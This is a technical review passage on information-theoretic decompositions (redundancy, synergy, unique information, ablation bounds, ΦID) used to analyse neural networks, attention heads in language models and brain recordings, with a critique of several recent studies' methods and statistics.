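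bits of uncertainty about the true class. The first term, $h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, is the uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong. The second covers which of the other classes is right if it is. The function $\varphi$ rises with $p$ up to the error rate of random guessing, so a given uncertainty implies a minimum error rate:

$$P_{\text{error}} \ge \varphi^{-1}\big(H(Y|X_1,\dots,X_n) + v_j\, I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)\big).$$

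Suppose a layer determines which of ten equally common digits an image shows. If 1 bit of this information depends on a particular neuron, any classifier using the layer must misclassify at least 13.5% of images once that neuron is ablated. If only 0.1 bits depend on it, the minimum is about 0.9%. Averaging over neurons gives a similar bound, in terms of $\bar v$, for ablating a randomly chosen neuron.

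The bound gives only the minimum damage because it describes the best possible readout. In the example with two copies, $A$ and $B$ both have zero vulnerability, so the guaranteed damage is zero. Zeroing either copy leaves the OR readout's accuracy unchanged, but zeroing $A$ halves the accuracy of the readout that uses only $A$.

Gutknecht and colleagues divide the increase in log loss exactly into the information lost and any increase in the mismatch between the readout and the best possible one. Log loss penalises a model according to the probability it gave the correct answer. Suppose the readout that uses only $A$ puts 99% probability on its answer. Zeroing $A$ raises its average loss from 0.01 to 3.33 bits. $B$ still holds the bit, so no information is lost and the whole increase comes from mismatch.

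The bound also requires that the ablation leave the other sources unchanged and that the output depend on the input only through these sources. Units in one layer of a simple feedforward network meet both conditions, but heads in different layers of a language model may not. In the toy network with a dormant backup, $A$ has a vulnerability of 1, so the bound would imply a 50% error rate after ablation, but the network makes no errors because $B$ changes. The residual stream of a language model can also carry information past the layer under study.

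### Zero, mean and resampled values

The ablation identity covers zero ablation, mean ablation and random resampling, because none of these replacement values depends on the current input. The remaining information is the same in all three cases, but the damage to a trained network can differ.

Suppose the OR and AND readouts add $A$ and $B$ and answer 1 if the sum is above a threshold of 0.8 for OR and 1.2 for AND. The table shows accuracy after an experimenter replaces $A$.

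| Replacement for $A$ | $A$ only | $A$ OR $B$ | $A$ AND $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| the mean, 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| its value on a random input | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| its value on an input with the opposite label | 0% | 50% | 50% |

$B$ still holds the whole bit in every row, so all the differences come from the readouts. The identity does not apply to the last row, which is the usual design for activation patching, because the replacement there depends on the label.

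Each way of replacing a component's activation has a drawback. Mueller considers zero ablation hard to justify unless the component's default value is zero. The mean can also be unnatural. If two neurons' joint activations always lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which no input produces. Resampling uses real values but is noisy. McGrath and colleagues used activations from 15 other prompts and found that averaging over them removed the ablated layer's direct effect, while results for single prompts varied widely. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, each method sets the signal to a strength that the experimenter doesn't control and that differs between prompts. Reporting results for several replacement values would show how much a conclusion depends on the choice.

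### Lesions in a digit classifier

Gutknecht and colleagues tested whether a neuron's vulnerability predicts the damage from disabling it. They used the eight-level digit classifier of Ehrlich and colleagues, which has three layers of five neurons. They calculated every neuron's vulnerability on the training images in ten trained copies, which reached 95.5% test accuracy on average. They then set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on 60,000 test images.

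More vulnerable neurons did more damage when removed, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over all 150 neurons. The next table gives the correlations for each layer, along with those for some common measures of a neuron's importance.

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Variation in activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
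| Taylor saliency (a gradient-based estimate) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Only vulnerability had a significant correlation in all three layers. The correlations concern the order of the neurons, so they don't show that the bound is close to the actual damage. The increase from the first layer to the third might occur because fewer fixed layers follow.

The researchers also trained networks with dropout in one of the three layers, setting one randomly chosen neuron to zero for each image. Dropout cut that layer's vulnerability by roughly two orders of magnitude and left the network's accuracy almost unchanged. Removing a neuron from such a layer reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the standard networks.

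Dropout probably helps in two ways. It spreads information so that no neuron is essential, and it trains later layers to work when a neuron is missing. The eight activation values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1 and don't include zero. Zeroing a neuron therefore gives it a value that never occurred in the standard networks but occurred throughout the dropout networks' training. Comparing several replacement values could help separate the two effects.

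Single-neuron vulnerability becomes less useful in wide layers. In an image autoencoder with up to 2,048 units per layer, Gutknecht and colleagues found that vulnerability was zero, up to numerical error, in every layer. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee any damage from removing a single unit, although removing one may still do harm. Treating a group of units as a single source gives a bound for removing the whole group. For the two copies of $Y$, the bound on the error rate is zero for removing either unit alone and 50% for removing both.

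## Unique, redundant and synergistic effects defined by intervention

PID and ablation can give different results for the same units, so some researchers calculate unique, redundant and synergistic effects from what happens when the units are changed. Of these methods, Stochastic Hi-Fi, which Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) present in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, is aimed most directly at neural networks.

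### Gains in different contexts

Stochastic Hi-Fi adapts Hi-Fi, a method that Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by training one model with the feature and one without it, then comparing their errors. This undervalues a feature that duplicates others. Hi-Fi repeats the comparison with different subsets of the other features and records how the feature's contribution changes. *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) extends Hi-Fi's scores to individual data points.

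Because Hi-Fi trains new models for each comparison, it describes the data and not any particular network. For two units that both copy a label, it finds only redundancy, whatever the original network's readout does. Stochastic Hi-Fi keeps the trained network fixed:

1. Choose a set $S$ of components to keep, such as input features or attention heads. Replace the others with background values, for example their values on other inputs, and call the network's average loss $L(S)$.
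2. For a component $i$ and a context $C$ (any set of other components), calculate the gain from restoring $i$, which is $G_i(C) = L(C) - L(C \cup \{i\})$.
3. Repeat this for every context, including the empty one, in which all the other components have background values. The gain there is the solo gain, $G_i(\varnothing)$.
4. Calculate the three scores:

$$U_i = \min_C G_i(C), \qquad R_i = G_i(\varnothing) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C G_i(C) - G_i(\varnothing).$$

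Each component's three scores add up to its largest gain. If another component can replace it, its gain is high alone and shrinks when the other is present, which counts as redundancy. If it needs a partner, its gain is small alone and larger with the partner, which counts as synergy. Unlike PID atoms, the scores don't divide up a joint total, so an effect that two components share appears in the scores of both.

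### Three-way XOR

Suppose a network correctly outputs the XOR of three independent fair bits, and the background values are also fair bits. If any input is set to a background value, the output is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the average squared error is 1/2. With all three real inputs, the error is zero. Restoring $X_1$ therefore gives a gain of 1/2 when both other inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Its smallest and solo gains are 0 and its largest is 1/2, so its scores are $(U, R, S) = (0, 0, 1/2)$. The other two inputs have the same scores.

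Aghilar and colleagues contrast this with signed interaction scores from game theory. These give each pair of features a single number, which users read as synergy if positive and redundancy if negative. One family, which includes the Shapley–Taylor index, counts only effects that belong to the pair itself. It gives zero here, because no pair affects the expected output without the third input. Another family, which includes the Shapley interaction index, averages the pair's effect over contexts. When the third input is present, the pair shifts the expected output by +1/2 or −1/2, depending on the correct answer. Otherwise the pair has no effect, so the average is +1/4 or −1/4. A user would therefore call the same mechanism synergistic on half the inputs and redundant on the other half.

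Pair scores do have this defect, but it comes from scoring nothing larger than a pair. In the same proof, a signed score for the whole triple is +1/2 or −1/2, which captures the full effect. The $(0, 0, 1/2)$ profile also loses information, since each input of a two-way XOR has the same scores.

The paper's headline claim that its method recovers up to 411 times more signal than pair scores is hard to reconcile with its theorem. For the Shapley interaction index, the theorem implies a ratio of 2 (1/2 against 1/4), but the paper also reports 411 for this index. Averaging the signed scores over inputs would explain the gap, because positive and negative values would cancel.

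### Ten attention heads in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues also applied the method to the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to". They chose ten attention heads from the circuit and evaluated all 1,024 subsets, replacing each missing head's output with its mean over 30 other sentences. The loss is the other name's score minus the correct name's, so a gain is an increase in the correct name's margin over the other. They averaged over 30 prompts and repeated the experiment with five sets of prompts.

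The table shows three of the heads. The first number in a head's name is its layer, and both numbers count from zero.

| Head | Role | Smallest gain (uniqueness) | Solo gain | Largest gain | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 9.6 | name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |

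Name movers copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the name that appears twice. Restoring head 10.0 alone lowers the margin, but restoring it in its best context raises the margin by 0.783. The difference between these two effects, 1.018, is the head's synergy. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching can barely detect heads like this one, since its score in their set-up equals the gain from restoring a head alone.

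That comparison uses an unusual baseline, because the solo gain is measured by restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated. Experimenters more often remove one head from an intact model, which corresponds to the context that contains all nine others. A poor solo gain is also unsurprising for a name mover, since the S-inhibition heads that guide it are among the nine. Its synergy may only reflect its dependence on earlier heads. In the intact model, head 10.0's output already reflects their guidance, so an observer might be able to read the answer from that head alone, in which case there would be no synergy in the PID sense.

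A head can have a high redundancy score because restoring it does harm in its worst context, not because another head supplies the same benefit. Head 9.6, for example, has a redundancy of 1.368, although it never raises the margin by more than 0.191. Aghilar and colleagues interpret a negative uniqueness as a sign of backup behaviour, but it could equally mean that the head has a harmful effect that other heads usually offset.

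For each pair of heads, the method compares their joint gain with the sum of their separate gains. Pair synergy is the largest amount by which the joint gain exceeds that sum in any context, and pair redundancy is the largest amount by which it falls short. The next table gives the averages for four kinds of pair, along with results from a larger analysis of 26 heads.

| Pair of roles | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
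|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

In the ten-head results, both kinds of same-role pair have more synergy than redundancy, and the paper's main text calls the S-inhibition pairs mildly synergistic. Redundancy is slightly larger only in the 26-head analysis. However, a caption describes same-role pairs as "redundancy-dominated", and an appendix says that this prediction held. The appendix also gives 0.193 as the largest difference between synergy and redundancy for any pair, which can't be right because the four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads average a difference of 0.380.

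The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of heads, which limits the 26-head analysis. The ten-head experiment took 21 minutes on one processor, and at that speed all 67 million subsets of 26 heads would take more than two and a half years. The larger analysis therefore presumably sampled its subsets, in which case it can miss the extreme contexts that determine the scores. The S-inhibition pairs suggest that it missed some. They involve the same four heads in both analyses, and every context from the smaller analysis is also a possible context in the larger one. A maximum over contexts should not have fallen from 0.200 to 0.148 unless the larger analysis missed some contexts or used different prompts.

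The scores depend on which components are in the analysis, even when they are calculated exactly, so scores from analyses of different sizes aren't comparable. Adding components adds contexts, so a component's uniqueness can only fall and its largest gain can only rise. Head 8.6's synergy rose from 1.348 to 2.568 between the two analyses, and its solo gain fell from 0.467 to 0.017.

### How background values change the category

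The choice of background value can change a component's category as well as its scores. In the earlier example, two units $A$ and $B$ both copy a label, and a readout adds them and answers 1 if the sum exceeds 0.8 (OR) or 1.2 (AND). The table gives $A$'s only nonzero score, with the error rate as the loss. $B$'s scores are the same.

| Background value | $A$ OR $B$ | $A$ AND $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | redundancy 1/2 | synergy 1/2 |
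| 1 | synergy 1/2 | redundancy 1/2 |
| the mean, 0.5 | redundancy 1/2 | redundancy 1/2 |
| the value on a random input | uniqueness 1/4 | uniqueness 1/4 |

For example, with zeros as the background, restoring $A$ alone fixes every error in the OR network, but has no effect if $B$ is already restored. In the AND network, restoring $A$ alone has no effect, but restoring it when $B$ is already restored fixes every error. With random values as the background, restoring $A$ has the same effects in both networks.

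Aghilar and colleagues say that the background defines what the method measures, and they recommend reporting results for several backgrounds. When they compared two kinds of random background on small synthetic datasets, redundancy and synergy scores differed by about 0.1 on average. That test doesn't cover background changes like those in the table.

### Can observed data separate synergy from redundancy?

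In their introduction, Aghilar and colleagues claim to prove that observational distributions cannot separate synergy from redundancy without intervention, but none of their theorems proves this. The XOR theorem compares two ways of summarising the same interventions, and the other theorems concern sampling error.

The claim is false as a statement about information, because every PID without negative atoms assigns 1 bit of synergy to the XOR and 1 bit of redundancy to two copies using only observed probabilities. But observed activations can't show how a fixed network uses two copies, so a narrower version of the claim is true.

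A method that uses intervention can still miss redundancy in the data. Aghilar and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic dataset with known unique, redundant and synergistic features. The method's scores correlated with the true roles at 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.91 for pair synergy, but only 0.19 for the redundancy of single features and 0.26 for pair redundancy. One possible reason is that a network trained on two redundant features can rely on just one of them.

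### Hi-Fi and MMI as opposite extremes

Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, study a version of Hi-Fi that uses conditional mutual information instead of prediction error. For two sources, its redundancy is the interaction information when that is positive, and its synergy is the size of the interaction information when that is negative, so at least one of the two is always zero. They prove that this version gives the smallest redundancy and synergy, and the largest unique information, of any PID without negative atoms. MMI, which treats everything the weaker source carries as redundant, gives the largest redundancy and synergy and the smallest unique information.

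| System | Measure | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog neurons | Hi-Fi | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0 |
| Cat and dog neurons | MMI | 0.531 | 0 | 0.211 |
| AND gate | Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| AND gate | MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |
| RdnXor | Hi-Fi | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RdnXor | MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hi-Fi is the cautious choice for claiming redundancy or synergy, because every non-negative PID gives at least as much of either as Hi-Fi does. MMI is the cautious choice for claiming unique information, and BROJA always falls between the two. Unlike BROJA, Hi-Fi distinguishes neurons with independent errors from exact copies, but it misses both the redundancy and the synergy in RdnXor because they cancel.

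With three or more sources, Hi-Fi's unique information is still an upper bound on the unique information in any non-negative PID, but its scores no longer form a PID. Finding the right context is also harder. Hi-Fi uses a greedy search that adds one feature at a time. This search finds no synergy in a three-way XOR because adding any single feature changes nothing. When one source copies the parity of the other two, the greedy search classifies its bit as unique, although the other two together also provide it. An exhaustive search finds that the bit is redundant.

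These guarantees don't extend to Stochastic Hi-Fi, although its formulas look almost the same. The proofs rely on conditional mutual information never being negative, but restoring a component to a fixed network can increase the network's loss, as happens with head 10.0.

Van Santen and colleagues also warn that whether two inputs interact depends on the scale used to measure the output. They show that a smooth AND gate has no interaction on the logit scale if its inputs add there, even though its output probabilities aren't additive. Likewise, two heads that contribute additively to GPT-2's score margin could appear to interact if the loss were the error rate.

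### Decomposing causal power

Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, keeps PID's lattice but replaces mutual information with the causal effect of a group of variables, defined as the largest difference that setting their values can make to the average outcome. The redundancy of a collection of groups is the smallest of their effects, and Möbius inversion then gives the atoms.

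For an OR gate whose inputs are independently on with probability $p$, setting one input changes the average output by $1-p$, and setting both can change it by 1. The redundancy is therefore $1-p$ and the synergy is $p$. When the inputs are rarely on, switching on either one usually changes the output, but when they are usually on, changing the output usually requires switching off both.

Jansma also tested a language model that rates the sentiment of sentences. He added words to openings such as "this movie is" and decomposed the change in the score. "Horribly bad" had strong negative redundancy, since each word lowers the score by itself. "Not bad" had strong positive synergy, and the effect of "really bad" was unique to "bad".

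When two balanced units copy a label and the readout uses only $A$, Jansma's method, unlike PID, assigns all the causal power to $A$. If the readout is OR or AND, the method assigns half to redundancy and half to synergy. As with Stochastic Hi-Fi, the results also depend on context. In one cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells, each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours. The neighbours' power over the cell is purely synergistic if the surrounding cells are equally likely to be on or off, but purely redundant if they are all off.

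Taking the minimum has the same weakness as MMI. If the outcome is the sum of two independent bits, setting either bit changes it by 1 and setting both changes it by 2. The method gives 1 unit of redundancy, 1 unit of synergy and no unique effects, even though the two effects are separate and add up. Stochastic Hi-Fi would give only unique effects if it used the same measure of gain. Jansma acknowledges criticism of the minimum and expects others to try different definitions.

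His proof that no atom is negative assumes that setting more variables never reduces the largest effect. This assumption holds for independent inputs but can fail in a network. Suppose $B$ normally copies a bit that also reaches the output by another route. The output is on when $A$ is on and $B$ matches that bit. Setting $A$ alone fully controls the output. Setting $B$ as well breaks the match half the time, so the largest effect of setting both is 1/2, and the synergy is −1/2.

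Jansma's method is practical for up to about five variables. He considers this a minor limitation, because decompositions of more variables are hard to interpret.

### SURD

*Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024) takes a different approach, called SURD, which decomposes the mutual information between a system's observed states and a future state without intervening. A follow-up, *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025), explains that SURD assigns redundant information first, then counts any additional information from the strongest single variable as unique, and any further information from combinations of variables as synergistic.

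SURD defines redundancy only among single variables, so five sources give fewer than 70 terms instead of the 7,579 atoms of a full PID. Jansma objects that this merges different kinds of influence. In the cellular automata he studied, redundancy between one cell and a pair of cells, for which SURD has no term, was clearly above zero.

His more basic objection is that a quantity computed from observed probabilities can't measure causation. Because SURD uses a future target, the target can't have caused the sources, but something else could have caused both. SURD gives 1 bit of redundancy for the two copies of a label, whichever readout the network has. Relying on observed probabilities is easier to justify for a system that nobody can manipulate, such as the climate, than for a neural network, where an experimenter can overwrite $A$.

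## Synergistic cores in brains and language models

SURD takes one future state as its target, whereas integrated information decomposition (ΦID) splits both the past and the future into parts. Neuroscientists have used ΦID to classify human brain regions as mainly redundant or mainly synergistic. In 2026, researchers applied the same analysis to language models and reported a "synergistic core" in the middle layers.

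### Sixteen atoms

An ordinary PID of two units' dynamics can treat their present states as the two sources and their joint next state as the target. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* that this decomposition shows where the information comes from but not where it goes. A bit that only the first unit holds now might later be in the first unit, in the second, in both, or only in their combination.

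ΦID tracks all of these cases. Information can have any of the four PID forms now and any of the four at the next step, which gives 16 atoms. An atom such as Unq₁→Red is information that only the first unit holds now and that both hold one step later. Mediano and colleagues sort the atoms into six modes:

| Mode | Atoms | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Red→Red, Unq₁→Unq₁, Unq₂→Unq₂, Syn→Syn | it keeps its form |
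| Copy | Unq₁→Red, Unq₂→Red | one unit's information spreads to both |
| Transfer | Unq₁→Unq₂, Unq₂→Unq₁ | it moves from one unit to the other |
| Erasure | Red→Unq₁, Red→Unq₂ | one of two copies disappears |
| Downward causation | Syn→Unq₁, Syn→Unq₂, Syn→Red | a joint property determines single units |
| Upward causation | Unq₁→Syn, Unq₂→Syn, Red→Syn | single units determine a joint property |

The word "causation" here describes a pattern in observed probabilities, and nobody has to intervene on the system to calculate it.

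Some two-unit systems have only one nonzero atom. Suppose the units are independent fair bits, and the next state is a random pair with the same parity as the present pair. Neither unit alone predicts anything about the next state, but the present parity determines the next parity, so there is 1 bit of Syn→Syn. If instead both units are always equal and flip together at each step, there is 1 bit of Red→Red.

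The brain and language-model studies use these two atoms, persistent synergy and persistent redundancy. Each describes a relationship between two units that lasts from one step to the next, while most of the other atoms describe information that changes form.

Calculating the 16 atoms requires a choice of PID and a definition of double redundancy, the information that both units hold now and both hold next. Without that definition, there are only 15 equations. Nine of these use ordinary mutual informations, and the other six use ordinary PID redundancies, which depend on the chosen measure. Mediano and colleagues use MMI, under which the double redundancy is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one unit's present state and one unit's next state.

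### Persistent synergy between unrelated units

MMI can assign persistent synergy to two independent units. If each unit holds an independent fair bit that never changes, the natural description is 1 bit of Unq₁→Unq₁ and 1 bit of Unq₂→Unq₂.

Persistent synergy is the units' synergy about the joint next state, minus their synergy about each unit's next state, plus their synergy about what the two next states share. Under MMI, the first term is 1 bit, because the target is a two-bit copy. The synergy about each unit's next state is zero. The last term is also 1 bit, because each next state carries one bit about the present pair and MMI treats equal amounts as shared. The total is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits. All the information that the present carries about the future therefore counts as persistent synergy, and the other atoms, some of them negative, sum to zero.

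The same happens with continuous data. For two independent Gaussian units, MMI's persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) is twice the information that the less predictable unit carries about its own next state. If the two units are exact copies, all the information is persistent redundancy instead. A high Syn→Syn value could therefore mean that two units process something jointly, or only that each varies smoothly and independently.

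Mediano and colleagues checked their results with a second measure, based on Ince's common change in surprisal. Across 1,053 datasets, values of the summary quantity ΦR computed with the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.95. But ΦR adds synergy and transfer, and MMI correctly gives a ΦR of zero for the two unchanging bits. Agreement on ΦR therefore doesn't test whether MMI measures Syn→Syn correctly.

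Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, object that ΦID depends on an arbitrary definition of redundancy. They start from synergy instead. For two sources, they build one model in which the second source adds no information about the target beyond the first, and another with the roles reversed. Synergy is the distance from the real distribution to the closest weighted blend of these two models. Persistent synergy uses four such models, each removing one link between a unit's present state and a unit's next state. In a system where each unit just flips its own state, this version finds only unique information.

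### Gradients in the human brain

*A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of decomposition to interactions between brain regions, combining functional and structural brain scans with the results of earlier studies. It found redundant interactions mainly in sensorimotor areas, between regions that are directly connected anatomically and form separate modules. Synergistic interactions were more typical of the higher-order networks involved in complex cognition. The synergistic core includes the default mode and executive control networks, which are far from the brain's inputs and outputs.

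According to *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, the proportion of synergistic interactions was significantly higher in human brains than in macaque brains, while the proportion of redundant interactions was about the same. This fits the idea that synergy supports human cognition but doesn't establish it, because the two species differ in many other ways.

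Gutknecht and colleagues applied their two averages, which don't depend on a redundancy measure, to resting brain recordings from 54 healthy adults. The recordings came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of brain activity. They divided the cortex into 62 regions and treated each region in turn as the target and the other 61 as sources. They measured information as transfer entropy, which is how much the sources' past helps to predict the target beyond the target's own past, and estimated it with a linear Gaussian model.

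Across regions, the degree of redundancy averaged 2.88 (range 1.76 to 3.91) and the degree of vulnerability averaged 0.55 (range 0.49 to 0.67). If no atom is negative, at least 45% of the transferred information would survive the loss of any one source region. With 61 sources, the average redundancy of 2.88 guarantees only that at least about 3% of the information is available from two or more single regions.

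Redundancy was highest in sensorimotor and parietal regions, and vulnerability was highest in orbitofrontal and cingulate regions. The sensorimotor result agrees with Luppi's map, although this study measures information flowing into a region and Luppi's measures information that persists in pairs of regions. Both maps also varied a lot between people. The median correlation between one person's map and the average of the others' maps was 0.37 for redundancy and 0.19 for vulnerability.

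Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano addressed the evolutionary question by simulating the same model of coupled oscillators on the anatomical wiring of human brains and of 123 other mammalian species, then applying their geometric version of ΦID. Persistent synergy in the human simulations was 12.1 standard deviations above the average for the other mammals, and persistent redundancy was lower. Because only the wiring differed, the simulations isolate the effect of anatomy, but the comparison includes no recorded brain activity.

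In the simulated human brain, persistent synergy and persistent redundancy rose and fell together across regions. Both were low in regions such as the medial occipital cortex and high in paracentral and dorsomedial frontal regions. In Luppi's gradient, by contrast, synergy and redundancy dominate at opposite ends. The findings aren't strictly contradictory, because Luppi's gradient concerns the balance between the two, which can change even if both increase. But they suggest that the map depends on whether researchers look at amounts or relative positions.

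### The language-model study

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, followed Luppi's method closely but replaced brain regions with attention heads. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model 60 prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and generate a 100-token response to each.
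2. At every token, record the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector. This gives one series of 100 numbers per head and response.
3. For every pair of heads, use ΦID to calculate persistent synergy and persistent redundancy between one token and the next, and average the results over the responses.
4. Average each head's values over all its pairs.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

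The resulting synergy-redundancy rank was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, showed the same inverted U when the researchers used its experts as the units of analysis.

They then repeated the analysis on copies of Pythia-1B saved at different points in training. The inverted U was absent at the start and appeared gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. But if each copy wrote its own responses, as the procedure implies, the text changed along with the network. An untrained model writes nonsense, and the heads' activations could vary over time differently when they process nonsense than when they process sentences. Feeding the same text to every copy would separate the effect of changes in the network from the effect of changes in the text.

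Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the pairwise values as connections in two networks, one for synergy and one for redundancy. In every model, the synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning that short paths connect most pairs of heads. The redundancy network had higher modularity, so it divided more clearly into groups. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the brain.

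Part of this resemblance may come from the method. Redundant heads behave similarly, and two heads that both resemble a third usually resemble each other, so redundant heads will tend to form groups in almost any system. Under MMI, persistent synergy can link any two units that vary independently, so synergistic connections will tend to run between these groups. Two very different systems could therefore share both features without processing information in similar ways.

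### What the rank leaves open

The rank is relative, so it can't show that synergy exceeds redundancy anywhere. Suppose three heads have average synergies of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 bits and average redundancies of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 bits. The third head ranks highest for synergy and lowest for redundancy, so it counts as the most synergistic, even though it has ten times as much redundancy as synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe the middle layers as dominated by synergy, but supporting that claim would require comparing the amounts of synergy and redundancy.

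They also rescale the layer averages to run from 0 to 1 so they can compare models of different sizes. This makes a small difference between layers look as large as a big one.

The researchers acknowledge that a norm simplifies a head's output. Many heads' norms might also rise together at punctuation marks or the start of a new sentence, which would make the heads look redundant even if their outputs differ.

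The choice of time step also matters. Within one token, information flows from early layers to late ones, but ΦID here compares one token with the next and treats heads in different layers as simultaneous. A relationship between two heads that lasts from token to token might reflect the text, which affects all the heads, more than any exchange between the two. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues note that a transformer allows several interpretations of time, but they use only this one.

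It isn't clear which redundancy measure the study used. Its methods section gives the formula for Williams and Beer's $I_{\min}$, but Riedl and Rosas say that it used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. MMI is more likely, because norms are continuous and the paper describes no binning, and because the researchers used software that Mediano and colleagues had published. The two measures can give different numbers, but both treat the two unchanging bits as synergistic. So if the norms of middle-layer heads vary more independently than those of other heads, either measure could produce a synergistic core without any joint processing.

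An analyst could test for this directly with a control that pairs one head's norms from one response with another head's norms from a different response. Each series would keep its own pattern over time, but the two heads would no longer have the same input text, so any remaining persistent synergy couldn't come from processing it together.

### Ablation, noise and fine-tuning

To find out whether the core matters to the models, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues intervened in four ways.

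| Intervention | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivating more and more heads or experts | most synergistic first; random order | larger change in the output for the synergistic order |
| Adding random noise to weights | most synergistic 25%; redundant core; random heads or experts | accuracy on mathematics problems fell most for the synergistic group and least for the redundant one |
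| Reinforcement learning on half the heads | most synergistic half; most redundant half; random half | highest accuracy for the synergistic half |
| Supervised fine-tuning on half the heads | the same three groups | no significant difference |

In the ablation test, the researchers fed the ablated model text that the intact model had written, and at each token they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-word probabilities. A higher divergence doesn't necessarily mean the model is damaged, because a model that phrases correct answers differently also diverges. The noise test measures damage more directly, using accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

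The ablation and noise results held across the models tested, with attention heads as the units in some models and experts in another. The main difficulty is that a unit's synergy rank depends strongly on its depth. Removing the most synergistic heads first removes mostly middle-layer heads, while removing heads in random order spreads the damage over the whole model. The redundant group consists mostly of early and late heads. None of the comparisons the paper describes controls for layer.

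The results could therefore show that middle layers matter more than others, or that losing many heads from neighbouring layers is worse than losing the same number spread out. Either could be true even if synergy played no role. A stronger test would divide the heads within each layer into a more synergistic half and a less synergistic half, then remove one or the other from every layer. If removing the more synergistic halves did more damage, depth couldn't explain the difference.

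Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret the small effect of noise in redundant heads as evidence that redundancy provides robustness. Without a control for layer, it is hard to attribute the small effect to redundancy. As with the two copies of a label, redundancy between two heads also doesn't establish that one can replace the other.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' results seem to conflict with earlier studies that removed whole middle layers from language models with little loss of performance. They suggest that those studies tested tasks that didn't require much integration. But their own ablation prompts included simple requests, such as correcting "He go to school every day", so testing this explanation would require comparing simple and difficult prompts.

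### The reinforcement-learning result

The fine-tuning experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it on the MATH training set for 5,000 steps, with five independent runs for each group of heads. For supervised fine-tuning, they used worked solutions from the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset.

Reinforcement learning on the synergistic half outperformed training on random heads with an effect size of about 1.4, and training on the redundant half with an effect size of about 5.0. These figures are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs. They indicate how reliably the groups differ, but not by how many percentage points. If runs typically vary by only 0.2 points, an effect size of 5 is a difference of 1 point.

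With five runs per group, the comparison with random heads is fairly weak. An ordinary t-test on an effect size of 1.4 gives a p-value of about 0.04. The comparison with the redundant half is much stronger, but those groups also differ most in depth.

The researchers evaluated each run on MATH at six points, from step 2,500 to step 5,000, and reported the best score. This adds some uncertainty, because picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. If the six scores varied independently around the same average, the best would exceed that average by about 1.27 standard deviations. A group whose scores had a standard deviation of 1 point between checkpoints would then gain about 0.6 points over a group with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, even if their true averages were equal.

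Selecting the best checkpoint can also make the effect sizes look larger. Hedges' g divides by the variation between runs, and under the same assumptions, the best of six scores varies only about two-thirds as much as a single final score. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of problems would remove the inflation in accuracy, but reporting the final checkpoint for every run would be simpler. Selection alone is unlikely to produce an effect size of 5.0, but it could matter for one of 1.4.

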